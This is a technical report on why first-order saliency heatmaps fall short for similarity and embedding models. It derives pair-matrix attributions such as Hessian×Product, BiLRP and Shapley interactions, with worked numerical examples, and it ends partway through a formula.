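# Why First-Order Saliency Maps Fall Short for Similarity and Embedding Models

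## Similarity models and the heatmaps used to explain them

A similarity model is a machine-learning model that takes two inputs and returns one number for how alike they are. Search engines use such models to rank documents against a query, and face verification systems use them to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The model turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers, and compares the two vectors. To learn why a pair got a high score, researchers often borrow the saliency map, or heatmap, from image classification. It colours each part of an input according to how much that part mattered to the output. Each heatmap covers only one input, even though the score depends on both.

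### Encoders, embeddings and three ways to compare them

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, called the input's embedding. A Siamese network uses one encoder, with the same weights, for both inputs. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the typical arrangement for text. A dual encoder has a separate encoder for each side, which suits inputs of different kinds. For example, CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores images against captions, has one encoder for images and another for text. Both designs process the two inputs separately until the last step, so a search engine can embed its whole collection in advance and compare only vectors when a query arrives. The similarity score depends on the inputs only through this single comparison of two vectors.

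Metric learning means training an encoder so that similar inputs get nearby embeddings. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, did this for faces with triplets of photographs: an anchor a, a second picture p of the same person, and a picture n of somebody else. Writing f for the encoder, their training procedure pushes the embeddings towards satisfying

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

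so that the anchor lies closer to the same person than to the stranger by a margin of 0.2. Each embedding has 128 numbers. To verify a face, the system measures the squared distance between two embeddings and checks it against a threshold. Earlier systems had trained a classifier over a fixed list of known people and then reused one of its inner layers, in the hope that it would carry over to new faces. FaceNet's output contains no list of people, so it can compare two strangers, and it reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person. Image retrieval, one of the applications that Zhu, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning*, set out to explain, works on the same principle: the system compares the query's embedding with that of every image in the collection and returns the closest ones.

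There are three common ways to compare two embeddings u and v. The dot product, u·v, multiplies matching components and adds the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. Squared distance, ‖u − v‖², adds up the squared differences between matching components, so a smaller value means a more similar pair.

| u and v | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Squared distance |
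|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) and (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | 2 |
| (3, 4) and (8, 6) | 48 | 0.96 | 29 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.08 |

Doubling v, as in the second row, doubles the dot product, leaves the cosine unchanged and raises the squared distance from 2 to 29. A pair can therefore become more alike by one measure and less alike by another. This can't happen when every embedding has length 1, as in the last row. The dot product then equals the cosine, and the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, which is why Zhu and colleagues treat the two as equivalent metrics. FaceNet's embeddings have length 1, so the squared-distance threshold of 1.1 that correctly separates the example pairs Schroff and colleagues print is equivalent to a cosine similarity threshold of 0.45.

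### How a heatmap explains a classifier

A classifier takes a single input x and returns a score for each class. F(x) denotes one of those scores, such as the score for "dog". An attribution assigns each feature xᵢ of the input (a pixel or a word) a number for its contribution to F(x). *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display, a heatmap in the shape of the image that is red where a pixel raises the score and blue where it lowers it. This attribution is first-order because each number belongs to a single feature. The methods below all produce first-order attributions, but in rather different ways.

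*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presents an early gradient method. It starts from a linear classifier, F(x) = w·x + b, where the size of the weight wᵢ shows how much pixel i matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. The saliency map shows their absolute values and takes one backward pass to compute. Boxes drawn from these maps located objects with a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, although the training labels named the objects without giving their locations. The winning entry, whose training included locations, had an error of 29.9%.

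A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, not how much the feature contributed to it. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investor whose final capital is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, correctly show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first investment supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000. Gradient×input, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, gives 105,000 and 10,000.

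Gradient×input still depends on the slope at one point, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input r, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from r to x:

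IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

In the example, with r = 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by 2 gives x the full credit of 1. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations where the older methods need one, and its result depends on the choice of r.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, works backwards from the output. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to F(x). LRP then splits each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they fed in. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢₖ to neuron k, it receives the fraction aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ of k's relevance. The total relevance stays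 the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this conservation and leave the splitting rule open. They acknowledge that conservation alone guarantees little, and construct a rule that conserves relevance perfectly but gives every pixel the same sign as the output, so that no pixel can count as evidence against it. With one common splitting rule, as Ancona and colleagues proved, LRP coincides with gradient×input in any network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

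Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network rather than at the pixels. The feature maps A₁, A₂, … in that layer still record rough position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each map to get a weight αₖ, then keeps the positive part of the weighted sum, ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ). The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 for VGG and AlexNet, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the score can be any differentiable output, not just a classifier's. Grad-CAM can therefore be applied to a similarity score, which is differentiable.

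Masking needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, which amounts to measuring F(x) − F(x with the patch covered). In a picture of a Pomeranian and a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and changed the top prediction to "tennis ball". The size of the square affects the map. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, only the larger patches emphasized the main subject.

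### Attributions that sum to the output

Much of the debate over these methods is about whether an attribution sums to the output, a property called completeness. An attribution is complete when the contributions of all features total F(x) − F(r), which equals F(x) if the neutral input r scores zero. The investor's 105,000 and 10,000 satisfy this condition. Integrated gradients satisfy it for practically any network, and LRP satisfies it by design, except for any share that a rule assigns to bias terms, the constants that a layer adds. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM generally do not satisfy it.

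Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that gradient×input equals integrated gradients from an all-zero input, and hence sums to the output, whenever multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Deep ReLU networks without bias terms have this property but are not linear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is therefore too strict in listing gradient×input as complete only for linear models.

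Attributions can add up to the model's output without showing how the features combined to produce it. Sarpong and Commey use the example F = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where integrated gradients from (0, 0) give each feature ½. If the product is replaced with the average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, the output and both attributions stay the same. The two heatmaps are therefore identical, even though each feature contributes independently to the average but has no effect on the product without the other. Masking also has trouble with the product. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole output, so each feature gets a contribution of 1, and the contributions total 2 for an output of 1.

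Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this. They asked whether removing a group of features always changes the output by the sum of those features' attributions. None of the methods they compared, including gradient×input, integrated gradients, LRP and masking one feature at a time, can meet this condition for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly. One number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to represent interactions.

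### What changes when the output is a similarity

That may be acceptable for a classifier, but a similarity score is built from products between the two inputs. Zhu and colleagues write down the last step of both kinds of model for a simple network that averages its final feature maps into a vector e. The classifier's score is Σₖ wₖeₖ, where the weights wₖ are fixed after training. The dot product of two embeddings is Σₖ eₖ(x)eₖ(y), so the embedding of y takes the place of the classifier's weights. Here y is the partner, the other input of the pair, which stays fixed while one explains x.

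A classifier applies the same "dog" weights to every photograph, but in a similarity model the weights change with the partner. For example, the two components of the embedding (3, 4) from the table above contribute 12 and 12 to the dot product with the partner (4, 3), but 0 and 20 with the partner (0, 5). Any heatmap of the same image therefore depends on the partner.

Researchers can still apply the classifier methods. With one input fixed, the similarity score is a function of the other alone, and its gradient gives a heatmap for that input. Swapping the roles gives a heatmap for the input that was fixed. This is still common practice. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) write in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* that explanations of image similarity often rely on gradient-based attribution maps.

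Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) argue in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* that methods for explaining classifiers do not carry over directly to similarity models. These methods often assume that the model is locally linear, whereas a dot product is bilinear, which means it is linear in each input only when the other is held fixed. Opitz and colleagues conclude that first-order methods are insufficient for similarity and that second-order attributions, which assign a score to each pair of features, one from each input, are needed. This seems too strong as a general claim, because a heatmap for one input is well defined when the other is held fixed, and whether it suffices depends on what one wants to find out.

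Users often want to know the correspondence between two inputs, meaning which region of one the model matches with which region of the other. Suppose two portraits get a high similarity score and both heatmaps highlight the eyes and the mouth. The two heatmaps alone don't show whether the model matched eyes with eyes and mouth with mouth, or whether one person's eyes account for most of the score through matches with both regions of the other face.

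Zeiler and Fergus ran an early test of whether a classifier represents the correspondence between matching parts in different images. They covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistently the network's features changed from dog to dog. At the fifth layer the inconsistency was 0.067 to 0.079 for eyes and noses, compared with 0.107 for random patches, so the network treated matching parts somewhat alike. By the seventh layer the gap had almost closed. The test required comparing the dogs with one another, so a heatmap of a single dog could not have shown this result.

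The question, then, is what exactly a per-input heatmap computes when the output is a similarity, and how much of the correspondence it loses.

The word "baseline" has two meanings in this literature. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the neutral input r from which an attribution measures change, while Eberle and colleagues use it for a simpler explanation method against which they test their own. To avoid confusion, the rest of this report uses "reference input" for the neutral input and "comparison method" for the simpler method.

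## Why a dot-product similarity is a sum over pairs of features

The dot product of two embeddings is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one from each input. A per-input heatmap leaves out these pairwise contributions. The decomposition is exact for both linear encoders and ReLU networks without biases, though the proof takes one line of algebra for a linear encoder and is longer for a ReLU network.

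### A linear encoder

Suppose the encoder multiplies an input x by a matrix W. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the vector that one unit of feature i adds to the embedding, so e(x) = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ. The partner's embedding is e(y) = Σⱼ yⱼwⱼ in the same way. Multiplying out the dot product of the two gives the formula from which Eberle and colleagues start:

s(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ xᵢ yⱼ

Here ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is the dot product of two columns of W. Every term contains one feature of x and one of y, so no term belongs to a feature of x alone. When both features have positive values, their term is positive if the encoder maps them to similar directions and negative if it maps them to opposing ones.

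For a case with two features per input, let the rows of W be (2, −1) and (1, 1). The columns are then w₁ = (2, 1) and w₂ = (−1, 1), with ⟨w₁, w₁⟩ = 5, ⟨w₂, w₂⟩ = 2 and ⟨w₁, w₂⟩ = −1. The inputs x = (1, 3) and y = (3, 1) have the embeddings (−1, 4) and (5, 4), so the score is −5 + 16 = 11. The four terms of the formula are:

| | y₁ = 3 | y₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |
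| x₂ = 3 | −1 × 3 × 3 = −9 | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 |

They add up to 11. A table like this, with a row for each feature of x and a column for each feature of y, is a pair matrix. If W left its input unchanged, only the diagonal would be non-zero, and the model would compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same place. The off-diagonal entries come from the encoder and allow a model to match an eye on the left of one photograph with an eye on the right of another.

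### A ReLU encoder, expanded near zero

Deep encoders are not linear, so Eberle and colleagues use a Taylor expansion, which rebuilds a function from its value and derivatives at some starting point. For a starting point (x̃, ỹ) it reads

s(x, y) = s(x̃, ỹ) + Σᵢ (∂s/∂xᵢ)(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + Σⱼ (∂s/∂yⱼ)(yⱼ − ỹⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ (∂²s/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ)(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)(yⱼ − ỹⱼ) + …

with all derivatives taken at (x̃, ỹ). The first-order terms each belong to one feature. The terms with a mixed second derivative, ∂²s/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ, each belong to a pair. The dots stand for second derivatives within a single input and for everything of higher order. For an arbitrary encoder all of these can be non-zero.

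The expansion becomes much simpler for a ReLU network without biases, because the encoder is then positively homogeneous, meaning that e(tx) = t·e(x) for every t > 0. Hesse and colleagues show that average pooling and max pooling preserve this property. Such a network is also piecewise linear, so it divides the input space into regions and is linear within each. Multiplying an input by a positive number does not change which neurons are active, so εx lies in the same region as x for any ε > 0, however small, and the encoder has the same gradient at both points.

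Now let the expansion start at (εx, εy), with ε just above zero. (At zero itself the ReLU has a kink and no derivative.) The constant term is s(εx, εy) = ε²s(x, y), which vanishes as ε shrinks. The first-order derivative for feature i of x is

∂s/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂eₖ/∂xᵢ) · eₖ(εy) = ε Σₖ (∂eₖ/∂xᵢ) · eₖ(y)

and it vanishes as well. The encoder's own slope has not shrunk, but the partner's embedding has, and no change to x can do much to a dot product with a vector that is almost zero. The mixed derivative is Σₖ (∂eₖ/∂xᵢ)(∂eₖ/∂yⱼ), which contains no factor of ε and so survives. The terms behind the dots are zero because both copies of the encoder are linear along the way.

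The constant term contributes exactly ε² of the score, the first-order terms 2ε(1 − ε), and the mixed terms (1 − ε)². At ε = 0.01, these shares are 0.01%, 1.98% and 98.01%. The result depends on starting the expansion near zero, since first-order terms would make up half the score if it started halfway to the inputs.

In the limit only the mixed terms remain:

Rᵢⱼ = xᵢ yⱼ · ∂²s/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ

Eberle and colleagues call this second-order attribution Hessian×Product, after the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A pair of features gets a large entry if both are present and the model's output depends on them jointly.

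Adding a ReLU after the matrix W in the earlier example changes the embedding of x from (−1, 4) to (0, 4), leaves that of y at (5, 4), and raises the score to 16. The first component is inactive for x, so its slope there is zero and only the second component, x₁ + x₂, contributes. Every mixed derivative equals 1, and the pair matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (9, 3), which add up to 16. The entry for x₂ and y₁ has changed from −9 to 9 because the ReLU removed the component in which those two features had weights of opposite sign.

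*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) points out that the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero everywhere, so earlier Hessian-based methods detect no interactions in such networks. To fix this, the paper replaces the ReLU with a smooth approximation before differentiating. A dot product doesn't need this approximation, because its mixed derivative is a product of two first derivatives, one from each side.

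### Why the entries sum to the score

That Hessian×Product is complete follows from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Differentiate both sides of eₖ(tx) = t·eₖ(x) with respect to t and then set t = 1:

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂eₖ/∂xᵢ = eₖ(x)

Gradient×input for one component of the embedding therefore sums to that component. Summing the pair matrix over both of its indices gives

Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂eₖ/∂xᵢ)(Σⱼ yⱼ · ∂eₖ/∂yⱼ) = Σₖ eₖ(x)eₖ(y) = s(x, y)

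This proof uses only homogeneity. In the journal version of their paper, Eberle and colleagues also require the encoder to be piecewise linear. Without that condition, the entries would still sum to the score, but individual terms involving only one input could be nonzero and cancel only when added together.

Two pair matrices can both sum to the full score and still divide it differently. Eberle and colleagues describe Hessian×Product as a reduction of Integrated Hessians, a method by Janizek and colleagues that applies integrated gradients twice. For the product x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Hessians gives a quarter of the output to each of the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1), and a quarter to each feature paired with itself, so half of the output is attributed to single features. Hessian×Product attributes all of it to the pair, which seems to describe the product better, because the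 product is zero whenever either factor is.

### One outer product per embedding dimension

The sum over k in the mixed derivative also shows how to compute the matrix. Write GI(eₖ, x) for the gradient×input map of the k-th embedding component, and ⊗ for the outer product, the table of all products between two lists of numbers. Then

R = Σₖ GI(eₖ, x) ⊗ GI(eₖ, y)

For the linear example the pieces are:

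| Component | Map for x | Map for y | Rows of the outer product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −3) | (6, −1) | (12, −2) and (−18, 3) | −5 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) and (9, 3) | 16 |
| Total | | | (15, −1) and (−9, 6) | 11 |

The formula combines ordinary first-order maps, each of a single embedding component rather than of the score. The two inputs do not need to share an encoder. In a dual encoder, the second map comes from the other network, and *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) derives a second-order method for any differentiable dual encoder.

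With h embedding dimensions, the computation takes 2h backward passes, which is 256 for an embedding of FaceNet's size. Eberle and colleagues would have needed many more to compare photographs of 128 × 128 pixels by the last feature layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, because that layer has 8,192 outputs for an image of this size. They therefore added a random projection down to 100 dimensions. This preserves dot products only approximately, so the explained score differs slightly from the original. The matrix also has about 268 million pairs of pixels, so they summed it over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which leaves 65,536 pairs of blocks and does not change the total.

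### Noisy derivatives and BiLRP

Hessian×Product is sensitive to noise in the gradients it uses. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that gradients in standard feedforward ReLU networks increasingly resemble white noise as the network gets deeper, though much less so in residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. Hessian×Product multiplies two such gradients, so both add noise to the result. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because large positive and negative entries can cancel in the total and still hide the pattern.

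Eberle and colleagues recommend BiLRP instead, which keeps the sum of outer products but replaces each gradient×input map with a layer-wise relevance propagation map. In most layers it uses a rule that multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before splitting a neuron's relevance among its inputs. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of 5 and −4. With γ = 0, the two inputs get 5 and −4, and BiLRP is identical to Hessian×Product. With γ = 0.5, the contributions become 7.5 and −4, and dividing each by their sum gives the inputs about 2.1 and −1.1. The total is still 1, but the cancelling parts are much smaller. A small non-zero γ also worked best in Eberle and colleagues' digit-matching test.

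### Where the sum is exact and where it is approximate

Biases break homogeneity by adding first-order terms. If the second component of the ReLU example has a bias of 1, the score becomes (x₁ + x₂ + 1)(y₁ + y₂ + 1) = 25. The entries of Hessian×Product do not change, so they still sum to 16. The remaining 9 consists of 4 from the terms in x alone, 4 from the terms in y alone, and 1 from the constant term.

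The proof does not strictly cover Eberle and colleagues' own image experiments, because the standard VGG-16 has biases, although they call the restrictions on ReLU networks minor. Hesse and colleagues measured how much biases matter in three image classifiers by comparing gradient×input with integrated gradients from zero, which are equal when there are no biases. With biases, the two differed by 79% to 98% on average. In versions trained without biases, they differed by at most 1.2%, and top-5 accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Anyone who trains a similarity model in order to explain it could probably leave the biases out without losing much accuracy. For a model that somebody else has trained, *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) gives a pair matrix that is exact for any differentiable encoder. The matrix is measured from a reference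 input whose embedding is shifted to zero, which requires fine-tuning.

Transformers, the networks behind most text encoders, cause more trouble. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, trace it to two kinds of layer. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of token vectors and computes the weights from the tokens themselves, so doubling the input changes the weights too. LayerNorm rescales its activations to a fixed variance, so doubling the input changes almost nothing. Euler's argument then gives a sum near zero where it used to give the output. Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction of relevance that gradient×input carries through LayerNorm is

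1 − Var / (c + Var)

where Var is the variance of the activations and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and c = 0.00001, a thousandth of one percent survives. In an encoder that ends with LayerNorm this happens on both sides of the dot product, and the total of the pair matrix shrinks by the square of that fraction. Cosine similarity raises the same difficulty, since dividing an embedding by its length also cancels any scaling of it.

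To fix this, Ali and colleagues propose treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants while computing the explanation. Both layers are then linear, and the sum holds again apart from biases. The drawback is that the explanation assigns tokens no relevance for their role in producing the attention weights.

In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) applied these rules to pairs of sentences. They trained a model based on BERT, a transformer text encoder, to count the nouns two sentences share, so they knew which word pairs should matter. BiLRP's pair matrices had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true matches. Hessian×Product reached 0.62, below the 0.67 from comparing the word embeddings directly. They used the rule with γ = 0 in all layers except attention, normalisation and activation functions, so BiLRP's improvement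 must come from its special treatment of those three. For transformers, then, the raw Hessian×Product formula is a poor approximation, even though the score is a dot product.

### A score that adds instead of multiplying

Pairs are needed because the score is a product. In the ReLU example without a bias, the score was (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) = 4 × 4. If the two sums were added instead, the score would be 4 + 4 = 8. Gradient×input would then give (1, 3) for x and (3, 1) for y, which add up to 8, and every mixed derivative would be zero. The heatmap for x would be (1, 3) for any y, and it would be complete because no feature of x would interact with a feature of y. With the product, doubling y doubles every entry of the pair matrix.

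Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) state the general result for integrated gradients in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*. If a model is a sum of single-feature functions, all its mixed second-order attributions are zero, and each feature's first-order attribution is exactly the change in that feature's function. A score of the form g(x) + h(y) has no interactions between the two inputs, but g may still contain interactions among the features of x, which a heatmap of x would not show.

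However, such a score could hardly serve as a similarity, because it ranks candidates by h(y) alone. A search engine using it would return the same documents in the same order for every query. The ranking can depend on the query only if the score contains interactions between the two inputs.

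## What a per-input heatmap computes when the output is a similarity

A per-input heatmap gives each feature of x the sum of its contributions with all features of the partner, so the heatmap for x consists of the row totals of the pair matrix, and the heatmap for the partner consists of the column totals. This is exact for gradient×input in ReLU networks without biases, and much the same holds for layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Shapley values. Each set of totals adds up to the whole score, but the two sets leave most of the matrix undetermined, so they don't show which features of x correspond to which features of the partner.

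### The partner enters as one fixed vector

Fix y and treat the score s(x, y) = Σₖ eₖ(x)eₖ(y) as a function of x alone. The numbers eₖ(y) are then constants, and the gradient is

∇ₓs = J(x)ᵀ e(y)

Here J(x) is the Jacobian of the encoder, the table of all derivatives ∂eₖ/∂xᵢ, with a row for each embedding component and a column for each feature. It depends only on x. The partner affects the gradient only through its embedding e(y). (With cosine similarity the gradient has a second term, because the length of e(x) also changes with x.)

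A search engine that stored its embeddings but deleted the images could still draw the heatmap for a query image. It could not compute the pair matrix, which also requires J(y), the derivatives of the partner's embedding with respect to the partner's features.

The same argument applies to methods that don't use gradients. If two partners have the same embedding, s(x, y) is the same function of x for both. Any method that explains this function, including masking, must therefore give x the same heatmap with both partners, even if they are laid out very differently.

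### Row totals and column totals

Gradient×input for feature i is then xᵢ Σₖ (∂eₖ/∂xᵢ) eₖ(y). For a ReLU encoder without biases, Euler's theorem allows one to replace eₖ(y) with Σⱼ yⱼ ∂eₖ/∂yⱼ. The heatmap value for feature i becomes

GIᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢyⱼ Σₖ (∂eₖ/∂xᵢ)(∂eₖ/∂yⱼ) = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ

which is the total of row i in the Hessian×Product matrix. Swapping the roles of x and y gives the column totals. The linear example with x = (1, 3) and y = (3, 1) confirms this:

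| | y₁ | y₂ | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 15 | −1 | 14 |
| x₂ | −9 | 6 | −3 |
| Column total | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The partner's embedding is (5, 4), so the gradient for x is (14, −1), and multiplying by x gives 14 and −3. The heatmap shows x₂ in faint blue, meaning that it slightly lowers the score. In the matrix, x₂ has a strong mismatch with y₁ and a fairly strong match with y₂.

The row totals and the column totals each sum to 11, so each heatmap accounts for the full score by itself, and the two together add up to 22. The maps therefore don't split the similarity into a part from x and a part from y.

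Biases add terms to the heatmap that the matrix does not contain. In the ReLU example with a bias, where the score was (x₁ + x₂ + 1)(y₁ + y₂ + 1) = 25, the row totals of Hessian×Product are 4 and 12, while gradient×input gives 5 and 15. The extra 1 and 3 are the features of x multiplied by the partner's bias, so they would remain even if the partner were blank.

### Why the result carries over to other methods

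The derivation used only two properties of gradient×input. One is completeness. The other is linearity, which means that the attribution of a weighted sum of outputs is the same weighted sum of their attributions. Write aᵢ(eₖ, x) for the value that some method gives feature i of x when it explains the embedding component eₖ. With the partner fixed, the score is a weighted sum of embedding components with weights eₖ(y), so by linearity the heatmap for x is Σₖ aᵢ(eₖ, x)·eₖ(y). If the method is complete, its map for component k of the partner sums to eₖ(y). Substituting this sum gives

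Σₖ aᵢ(eₖ, x)·eₖ(y) = Σⱼ Σₖ aᵢ(eₖ, x)·aⱼ(eₖ, y)

The right-hand side is a row total of the matrix Σₖ a(eₖ, x) ⊗ a(eₖ, y). The matrix depends on the method, but the heatmap always consists of the matrix's row totals.

For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), this matrix is BiLRP. LRP splits a neuron's relevance in proportions that do not depend on how much relevance there is, so doubling the relevance of an embedding component doubles all the relevance propagated from it. This gives the linearity, as long as the final dot product also uses the basic splitting rule. Completeness is less certain. Biases break it, and so do rules that dissipate relevance on the way down, as Eberle and colleagues point out. For the row totals to match the heatmap of x, LRP has to conserve relevance only on the partner's side. If it kept 90% of every component's relevance on that side, the row totals of BiLRP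 would be 90% of that heatmap.

A better attribution method such as BiLRP gives cleaner matrix entries, and therefore cleaner row totals, but the heatmap still adds up the entries in each row.

Integrated gradients needs no assumption about homogeneity. Let r be the reference input for x and r′ the one for y. The pair matrix of Möller and colleagues is

Mᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − rᵢ)(yⱼ − r′ⱼ) Σₖ J̄ₖᵢ(x) J̄ₖⱼ(y)

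where J̄ is the Jacobian averaged along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one. Summing over j turns the partner's half of the formula into eₖ(y) − eₖ(r′), the change in the partner's embedding along its path. The row total is therefore the integrated gradients map of x with partner y, minus the map of x with partner r′. If r′ has an embedding of zero, as in Möller and colleagues' adjusted models, the second map vanishes and the row totals are exactly the integrated gradients map with the partner fixed. For other models, the difference depends on how similar x is to the reference input.

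Janizek and colleagues prove a matching result for Integrated Hessians, a method that applies to any differentiable model. They show that the entries in a feature's row of the matrix sum to that feature's integrated gradients attribution. The matrix also contains pairs of features from the same input, because the method treats all the model's inputs as a single list of features.

### Shapley values and the halved pair

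If the other input is held fixed, each feature of x gets full credit for what every feature pair it belongs to contributes to the similarity. If the features of both inputs share the credit, each feature in a pair gets half.

A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features, one at a time, to a blank input. It comes from cooperative game theory, which uses it to divide a group's earnings among its members, called players. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2022) applies it to image search with two games. In the first-order game, the players are the regions of one image, and the other image stays intact. Regions that have not joined show a background signal, such as a blur. In the second-order game, the regions of both images are players, so both images start out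 as background.

With a linear encoder and a background of zeros, adding region i of x in the first-order game raises the score by its row total no matter which other regions of x are already present, so its Shapley value is the row total. In the second-order game, xᵢ contributes to the score only through the regions of y that have already joined. The contribution Rᵢⱼ therefore appears when the later of xᵢ and yⱼ joins. Each is the later one in half of all orders, so each gets Rᵢⱼ/2 on average.

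For the linear example, the second-order game gives 7 and −1.5 to the features of x, and 3 and 2.5 to those of y. The four values sum to 11, so the double counting is gone. Halving the values doesn't change the pattern within each heatmap, so the halved map looks the same as the full one once a plotting program rescales the colours.

Integrated gradients also halves the contributions if both inputs move from zero to their actual values together. The slope with respect to x then grows in proportion to the partner's embedding along the path, and its average is half its final value. The even split depends on the encoder being homogeneous, as Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, show with the function x₁ + x₁x₂². At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 the output is 5, of which 4 comes from the interaction x₁x₂². Three methods credit it as follows:

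| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.33 | 2.67 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Gradient×input counts the interaction three times, once for each factor in x₁·x₂·x₂. In a dot product of two homogeneous encoders, it counts each pair twice, once in each heatmap. Baniecki and colleagues also prove that the other two methods give a feature its individual effect plus a share of its interactions. In their example, x₁ has an individual effect of 1, but x₂ has none, so all its credit comes from the interaction.

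A token's share of an interaction can also be something other than half or all of it. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) explains a CLIP score by randomly masking input tokens, which are image patches and pieces of caption text, and keeping each with probability p. It then fits a model with one term for each token and one for each pair of tokens. A token's first-order value is its own term plus p times the sum of its pair terms. At p = 0.5, the token gets half of each pair term. As p approaches 1, the other tokens are almost always present, so the token gets nearly all of each pair term, as it does when the partner is fixed.

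For a nonlinear encoder, the Shapley heatmap can differ a lot from gradient×input. In the ReLU example without a bias, whose score is 16, gradient×input gives 4 to x₁ and 12 to x₂, while Shapley values with the partner fixed give 9 and 7. The first embedding component is inactive for the full input x = (1, 3) but active when x₂ is blank, and x₁ gets credit for that. Applying Shapley values to each embedding component separately gives a pair matrix with rows (8.5, 0.5) and (3.5, 3.5), whose row totals are 9 and 7. The two heatmaps rank the features differently because they are totals of different matrices.

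Hamilton and colleagues derive both kinds of explanation from Harsanyi dividends. The dividend of a group of features is what the group adds beyond the dividends of all its smaller subgroups. For a linear encoder with a zero background, a single region has a dividend of zero, since one of the two images is still blank. The pair of xᵢ and yⱼ has the dividend Rᵢⱼ, and larger groups have a dividend of zero. The Shapley values split each dividend equally among the members of its group. The Shapley–Taylor index attributes the similarity to pairs, splitting the dividends of larger groups equally among the pairs inside them.

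Hamilton and colleagues work this out for a network that averages its last feature maps over P positions. Write xₖ(p) for the value of feature map k at position p of the query, and yₖ(q) for the same at position q of the retrieved image. With zero backgrounds, the two results are

pair (p, q): (1/P²) Σₖ xₖ(p) yₖ(q)

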